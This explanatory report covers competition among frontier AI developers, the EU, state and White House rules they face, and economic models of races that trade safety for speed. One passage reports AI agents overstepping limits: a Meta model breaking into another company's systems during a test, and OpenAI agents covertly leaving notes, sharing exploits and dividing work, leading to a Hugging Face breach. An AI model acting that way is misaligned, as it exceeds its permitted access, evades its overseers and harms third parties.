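# Competition, compliance and risk-taking among large AI developers

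## What race are AI companies in, and what rules do they face?

Large AI companies compete to build the most capable models, and many researchers, officials and executives believe that this competition makes them less careful. The usual name for this is race dynamics, in which each company's speed and caution depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate these companies, which have also published their own policies on how to handle dangerous models. People disagree about whether the rules slow the race or add to the pressure, and about whether a company keeps to its own policy once a rival pulls ahead.

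### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin counts four at the top: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta also trains advanced models. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) describes these models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

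The companies compete for customers, including governments. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic gained consumers, though, rising to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days.

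They also compete for capital. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay its listing. AI stocks fell that week, after several company heads had called for slower development. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for executives who sincerely want to.

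Staff and computing power are scarce too. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers announced they were leaving to found a startup, Discovery Loop. Anthropic began hiring a team to design its own chips, although it already had supply agreements with Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and its rival Google.

The last prize is a lead in automating AI research. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable AI models, which can then build better ones still. A company's lead could widen without further effort, because the company with the best model would also have the best research assistant. In September 2026, the heads of the four top companies, concerned that AI could improve too quickly for humans to control, endorsed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. On September 29, six companies signed a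 voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, using thousands of chips. It then shapes the model's behavior through fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which scores its answers and adjusts it to earn higher scores. Staff, sometimes joined by outside testers, then check whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone build a biological weapon, and try to get past its safeguards. If the results call for it, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds filters, or tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Managers then decide whether and how to release it, sometimes to a few trusted partners before the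 public. By then, staff may have been using the model inside the company for some time.

At every step after training, a developer can save time in ways that reduce safety. It can shorten the tests, or run them on an early version but not the final one. It can give outside testers days when they need weeks, or let its own staff use the model before testing ends. Filters also take time, because a badly tuned filter blocks harmless requests and annoys customers. Outsiders can rarely see these shortcuts, and a customer cannot tell from the product how long testing took.

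Some harm happens before release, so a careful release decision can't prevent it. Nolan describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained internet access through a contractor's mistake and broke into another company's systems. At OpenAI, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) working on an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. They then shared partial exploits and divided up the work, and the episode led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

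### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. For example, a company might commit in advance that if tests show a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company won't release it until certain protections are ready.

Legislators have since written the idea into law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear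 weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Large developers must describe how they set capability thresholds, what protections they apply, how they use outside assessors, and how they review all this before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Each company decides what to commit to, including where to set the thresholds, and the Act requires it to keep those commitments. It may lower the thresholds if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within thirty days.

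### The rules and their status

Compliance pressure means the costs, deadlines, reviews and legal risk through which rules affect a company's decisions. As of December 2026, it comes mainly from the European Union, a few American states and the White House.

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber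 offense and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce its risks, ask for its withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The office starts with technical talks with the company, and the Commission expected those talks to continue much as before once enforcement began.

The postponed parts of the Act concern "high-risk" uses. Rules for AI in areas such as hiring and law enforcement now start on December 2, 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. The delay does not change frontier developers' main duties, but it does show that competition affects how governments regulate. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to worry that strict rules would weaken Europe against American and Chinese firms.

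California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who disclose serious risks, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

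New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Breaking their own safety framework counts as a violation. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

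The sums differ greatly between jurisdictions. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum comes to $300 million.

The main federal instrument is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a pre-release review, in which a government or outside body tests a model before the public can use it. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory license. PBS reported that Trump had called off an earlier signing event because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

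Leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting on August 4, 2026. The administration has kept the text private, so its contents are known only from press accounts. Nolan's sources and other reports describe a review of closed models that are nearly ready for launch, with limits on the developer's own use of the model during the review. Open-weight models appear to be excluded.

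In June, members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026), so companies planning for compliance cannot be sure which rules will last.

### Three claims about risk

The debate joins three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that competition leads companies to invest faster and accept more danger than they would alone. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. Evidence for the claim would include companies cutting testing or loosening their frameworks soon after a rival's advance, or people in experiments gambling more once they fell behind. The claim would be weaker if customer demand explained the pace equally well, or if companies regularly held back finished models while their rivals went ahead. Every frontier developer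 has rivals, so nobody can observe what one would choose alone, and researchers have to rely on economic models and experiments instead.

Another possibility is that compliance adds to the pressure. Speed and risk need to be measured separately, because a rule can delay a release without making the model safer. Evidence that compliance adds pressure would include companies bunching launches just before a deadline or moving safety staff from testing to paperwork. Longer testing with no shortcuts elsewhere would be evidence against it. The effect may depend largely on whom a rule covers. A rule that binds every competitor equally could relieve the pressure, because no company would lose ground to a rival by obeying it. The American review does not bind every competitor equally if it doesn't cover open-weight developers.

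The remaining claim is that companies can offset these pressures by governing themselves, through technical safeguards and promises. The best evidence for this would be a company that gave up revenue or a lead to keep a promise, or safeguards that held against determined attack. Evidence against it would be companies weakening their promises as soon as keeping them required such a sacrifice. A promise that has never required one is weak evidence either way. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives".

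### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on these questions. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts answered in all three. Experts rated harm only for risks within their expertise, so each of 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

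The researchers defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states for strategic or economic advantage, which increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average if organizations carried on as usual, level with two other risks at the top of the list, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with about 21% for each of the other two.

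When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments, the chance they gave for competitive dynamics fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. They may think the race is easier to control than other dangers. The drop could also be partly due to the high starting figure, which had further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations. The scenario was also only one sentence long, so different experts may have pictured different policies.

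The percentages are best read as a measure of concern. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and in earlier forecasting research such specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters did. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results. A bigger problem for the claim about competition is that the definition already includes the assumption that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The ratings therefore show how much harm experts expect from a race, but cannot establish that companies cut corners because of one.

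The experts judged AI users and the public to be the most exposed to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them. Several experts named pressure to race and the advantage of moving first as causes of the worst dangers. Saeri and colleagues argue that reducing the risks is difficult because a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

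## Why would a company accept more risk than it wants to?

By the 1970s, economists were studying how competition affects companies' decisions in patent races. Their models explain why rivals hurry, and later models add the possibility that the winner causes a disaster.

### Patent races

When the first company to reach a market earns far more than the second, competition becomes a race, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues explain in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). Suppose two companies are looking for the same drug. Patients gain if the drug arrives a month earlier, whichever company finds it. Finding it a month earlier may also decide which company gets the patent, so each company has a reason to hurry beyond the benefit to patients.

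*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents an early model of such a race. Each company pays for research and finishes at a random date, which tends to be earlier if it has spent more. The first to finish takes the whole prize. As more companies join, each spends less, but the first discovery comes sooner. Each company spends more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances of winning. Economists call this harm an externality, an effect of a decision on people other than the one who makes it.

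*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows that the result depends on the loser getting nothing. In one numerical example, two identical companies compete for a single prize. Each puts in about twice the effort that would maximize their combined profit (0.167 against 0.085 on the model's scale). The discovery takes three years on average, instead of the almost six it would take if they cooperated. In a second example, the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free. Each company then puts in less effort than would maximize their combined profit (0.073 against 0.129), because it can wait for the other to make the discovery. In general, companies overinvest only if staying in the race is worth more to them than copying the winner.

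"Too much" here means too much for the companies' own profits. Society may benefit from more research than is profitable for the companies, since customers gain from a discovery and other researchers learn from it. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovating company. Gilbert's review of research on competition and innovation also reports that the social return is higher. A race that wastes the companies' money can therefore still be good for the public, although none of these models includes the possibility of an accident.

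Companies that fall behind sometimes give up. Fudenberg and colleagues found that companies compete hard when they are nearly level, but that a follower drops out once it has no hope of taking the lead, even if it could still win by luck. Followers stay in if they can leapfrog the leader, which can happen when research has several stages and a lucky result at one puts the follower in front, or when the leader learns of a rival's progress only after a delay. AI companies meet the second condition at least partly, because they use new models internally before their rivals see them.

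### A race that can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

Every team has a capability, c, which represents its skill. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. That level is the chance that the AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

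A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That would give it a chance of just under s − Δ of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking the leader therefore pays only if

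s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team's safety.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is then 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, and would rather do that than let the leader succeed. The leader would respond by going slightly lower, the follower would go lower again, and this would continue until the follower's safety reached zero and the leader's reached 0.3. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals take turns lowering safety because each fears losing to a less careful one.

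With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The follower could still win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, for a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

The leader wins in both cases. It would also have won if both teams had been completely safe, because it is more capable. It takes the risk only to keep the follower from overtaking, so a company in this position accepts more danger than it wants and gets nothing extra for it.

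Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
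| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average from a small cut in safety, but a leader that can see a close rival knows it has to make the cut to stay ahead. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and skill matters little.

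The percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams race once, choose their safety level once, and know exactly how much risk they are taking. It does show that a race can produce high risk even if every team dislikes disaster and none is reckless by nature.

### A collective action problem

Six years later, three researchers then at OpenAI applied this reasoning to companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and companies can still compete on everything else. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but it benefits customers,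 while competing by cutting safety leaves the public worse off as well as the companies.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both are careful. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. If neither is careful, each gets 1. Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cut corners and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Suppose instead that fines or lost customers reduce the payoff for being the only one to cut corners from 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

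Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning that a company thinks its rival is more likely to be careful. The other four change the payoffs: a bigger reward when both are careful (the 3), a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain from cutting corners alone (the 4), and a worse outcome when both cut corners (the 1). In the first version of the example, trust alone would not help, because even a company that was sure its rival would be careful would earn more by cutting corners.

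Close competition increases the pressure to accept more risk, because a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead. A promise to cooperate can reduce that pressure. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Dealing with the same rivals repeatedly also helps, because a company that cuts safety now can expect them to do the same later.

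Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies don't face a simple choice between being careful and being careless. A company may underinvest in safety without realizing it, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. They also say they are analyzing a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

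*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the incentive to race into parts and quantifies each. Its model covers a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

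Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Safety knowledge grows every month, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three companies stand to gain.

A company that takes a month longer gets its money later, which costs it 0.25% a month in the model (discounting). It is also less likely to win the commercial prize, which tends to go to whoever arrives early (the contest). The delay makes all three companies safer, but the company counts only the benefit to itself. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

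Together these determine a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a month's delay must bring before a company will accept it. Danger here means hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and 1% means a reduction of 0.01. A common rule, which is a limit that binds every competitor equally, would slow all three companies together. None would lose ground, and as a group they would count all of the danger, so the hurdle would be only the 0.25% for discounting. For a racing company the hurdle is

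N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three companies, a rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25%, the hazard externality for 0.5% and the contest for 7.5%. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high as the hurdle under a common rule.

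The table gives Gan's results for different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
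| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table comes close to halting capability research, but takeoff still happens because computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47%. The rule maximizes the companies' combined profits, without counting what the public would gain from better AI or lose in a catastrophe.

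The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap to the contest. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the externality strengthen each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates finds every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as attractive.

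Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share of the gap fell to 69% when the contest was removed first and 20% when it was removed second. The average was 44%, so on average the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does.

### What the calculation assumes

The main inputs (the year-and-a-half takeoff, the 75% risk and the three companies) come from a scenario in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and gave the numbers "for the sake of example".

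Gan also assumed the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, choosing the value that makes racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research. At that speed, discounting and the hazard externality explain less than a tenth of the hurdle, so the contest has to explain the rest. The contest's large share therefore follows mostly from the assumed speed and danger. It shows how much the prize would have to matter to companies if they raced that fast despite such a risk, but it isn't evidence that they do.

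The model does not fit takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes companies settle on 50%. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a company gains more by getting through them quickly. When Gan kept the contest at its original strength, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff raced at the maximum of 95%.

The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past 50%, leaving nothing to attribute to the prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, but they did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

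### More companies and open publication

Each additional company gives the others more reason to accept risk, because they have one more rival to beat and a larger share of the danger falls on someone else. This result assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five companies.

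Open publication reduces the pressure to take extra risk. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, because each company's research would move all of them forward together. The contest and the hazard externality would disappear, and companies would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Actual publication falls short of this because companies release findings late and keep some private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

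This seems to conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, but companies share different information in the two models. In Armstrong's older model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can still win by cutting safety, so two equal teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all. In Gan's ideal case, companies share the findings themselves, and cutting safety puts no one ahead. A rule that forced companies to reveal their progress but not their methods would be closer to Armstrong's model.

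### Is there a single prize?

In all these models, the danger depends on how much better it is to come first. So far, coming first in AI has brought only a temporary lead. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of AI models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in 2025, and no model led in every use.

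A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that chatbot users also routinely use two or three services, though its respondents were more tech-savvy than the general public. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026).

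Still, winning a customer is worth a lot. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Most new developers offered open models, while the number of companies selling closed models stayed fairly stable. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability but handled less than 30% of the traffic.

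The market therefore resembles a series of small races in which the losers earn something and can try again. Doraszelski's reasoning implies that this should reduce overinvestment, but companies still have an incentive to hurry. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can race indefinitely to stay ahead. They also note that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and know more about the market and the rules. Frequent changes of leader show that leapfrogging is possible, which gives followers a reason to keep going.

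Recursive self-improvement could turn these small races into one large one, since a company with a lead in automated research might never lose it. Sales data from 2025 can't show whether that will happen, but executives who believe the winner will keep its lead have a reason to race now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### Does safety cost speed?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution slows a team down. Askell and colleagues give practical reasons to expect this: companies have to spend money and time on testing, preparing data and studying a system's effects, and they may have to give up profitable products.

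In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) dispute that safer development has to be slower. They argue that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation, and that for now governments should avoid overregulating and build the expertise to regulate well later. But their argument is about public policy. A government can train its own experts without delaying anyone's model, while a company that gives outside testers another month has to delay its release by that long.

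The line between safety research and capability research is also unclear. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company would do that work even if no rule or promise required it. Precautions conflict most with speed when customers never notice them, as with longer testing or limits on how staff use an unreleased model.

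Better safety methods could encourage companies to go faster. Gan tested what would happen if safety research produced knowledge 25% faster. If companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing companies respond by increasing the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In this model, slowing down helps only if companies learn about safety in the extra months. Otherwise, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them.

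### Do customers and liability punish accidents?

Drug companies also want to be first, yet they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. In 2019, they doubted that AI companies faced equally strong pressure. Their reasons come from economic theory and other industries, not from data on AI accidents.

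Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product only if they know the product is unsafe. They can't inspect a neural network for danger, and even its developers struggle to predict how it will fail. Accidents can reveal which products are unsafe, but relying on them works badly if the first could be catastrophic. Anthropic gained downloads after it refused the Defense Department's terms, which suggests that some customers do reward restraint, but that refusal was public, unlike the length of a company's safety tests.

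Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. Just as faulty car brakes can injure pedestrians, a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can hurt people who never used it. Those people can't respond by buying something else. A court could make the company pay, but harms such as a general loss of trust in online information are hard to trace to one developer.

Askell and colleagues add that people at AI companies care about more than profit. Staff and investors may push for safety even when it costs money, so a model that assumes companies seek only profit is something like a worst case.

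Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. A disaster that causes ten times as much damage as the company is worth costs its shareholders no more than one that only just bankrupts it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest accidents.

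## When is the pull to take risks strongest?

In economic models from 2025 and 2026, the pressure on companies to take risks changes with the number of rivals, the advantage of releasing first, the level of danger and how much companies can see of one another's progress. Two researchers also had pairs of participants play a race for money to find out how people behave when they fall behind.

### The number of rivals

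*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as humans. Each company divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down, so it is less likely to finish first.

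If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Extra rivals usually increase the danger in the models of Armstrong and Gan as well.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company expects to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk. When there are more companies than that, a company expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

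As a made-up example, suppose that building AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 10. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 1 and the others get nothing. A company with no rivals would expect −1.2 on average from building AGI (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10), so it would not try. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, a company that stays out can expect −2 (−0.2 × 10), while one that joins with an even chance of winning can expect −1.6 (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 10). Joining is therefore better, unless the company's entry raises the chance of catastrophe above about 24%. This reasoning could explain why some company heads warn of catastrophe and still invest billions.

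Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. If the number of companies is below it, extra resources lower the chance of catastrophe, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster; above it, they raise that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when few companies are competing.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of companies. In its model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps the company win customers or a conflict, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful company.

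A company that is more careful than its least careful rival loses strength without making anyone safer. All companies therefore end up equally careful, and how careful they can be depends only on the company that most wants to win. They can hold to a given level of restriction only if loosening it by 1% would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least

d × (N − 1) × v / (N × (N + v)) percent

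where N is the number of companies, v is the value of winning to the company that wants it most (a catastrophe costs 1), and d measures how much a small advantage in strength decides the contest. A higher figure means a stronger pull toward risk. If v is 0.5 and d is 1, the figure is 0.10 with two companies and 0.07 with five. Two rivals are the worst case, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field. This holds as long as winning is worth less than a catastrophe would cost. If it is worth more, a third company makes matters worse.

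A merger that reduced four leading companies to three would make the race safer in the 2026 model if the industry's total resources stayed the same, but more reckless in Polborn's earlier model whenever v is below 1. The 2026 model seems closer to frontier AI in one respect, because safety work uses up resources in both, while restrictions in the earlier model only reduce strength.

Risk-taking may also depend on which companies compete with each other, not just on how many there are. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated races on networks in which linked players competed and the more successful strategies spread. The shape of the network made almost no difference when every player had the same number of links, but unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions when a few players had many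 more links than the rest.

### Releasing first or waiting

A company can also take a risk by releasing a finished product before it knows whether the product is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release in the first of two periods or wait for the second. Each company's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A company that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. If the product is unsafe, it causes an accident, and the company pays L in liability and withdraws it. A company that waits can test its technology privately, but the test may miss a problem.

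The first company to release a safe product keeps a market share of k, which is more than half, even after its rival enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. User data improve the product, customers find it hard to switch, and a company with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster.

Suppose first that private tests are perfect. A company that waits then avoids all accidents. The model assumes that a product released untested loses money on average in its first period, so the two companies together would earn most if both waited. The expected loss from an early release is λL − (1 − λ). The gain from getting ahead of the rival is

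δ × (1 − λ) × (1 − λ + ρλ) × (k − ½)

where δ (delta) is the weight of the second period compared with the first, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the risks of the two technologies are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

If the gain is larger than the loss, each company releases early whatever the other does, which produces a race to the bottom. If the gain is between half of the loss and all of it, each company does what it expects the other to do, because two companies that release together split the market and, with it, the first-period loss. If both then release early, Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out".

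For example, if a technology has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1.2 and both periods count equally, the loss from an early release is 0.1. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market and the two technologies have unrelated risks, the gain is 0.0625, and the companies may or may not race. If the risks are identical and the share is still 75%, the gain is 0.125 and both release early. If the first mover keeps only 60% and the risks are unrelated, the gain is 0.025 and both wait.

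Similarity between AI systems adds to the pressure to take risks. A head start benefits a developer only if its rival also turns out to have a safe product and enters the market, which is more likely when their systems are similar. Choi and colleagues say AI systems have become more alike because most of them build on a small number of underlying models.

Similarity can also make companies wait. If two technologies share the same flaws, a company can learn about its own technology by watching what happens to its rival's. This information is most useful when private tests are poor, and each company may then prefer to let the other go first. Sometimes neither releases early, even though their combined profits would be higher if both did.

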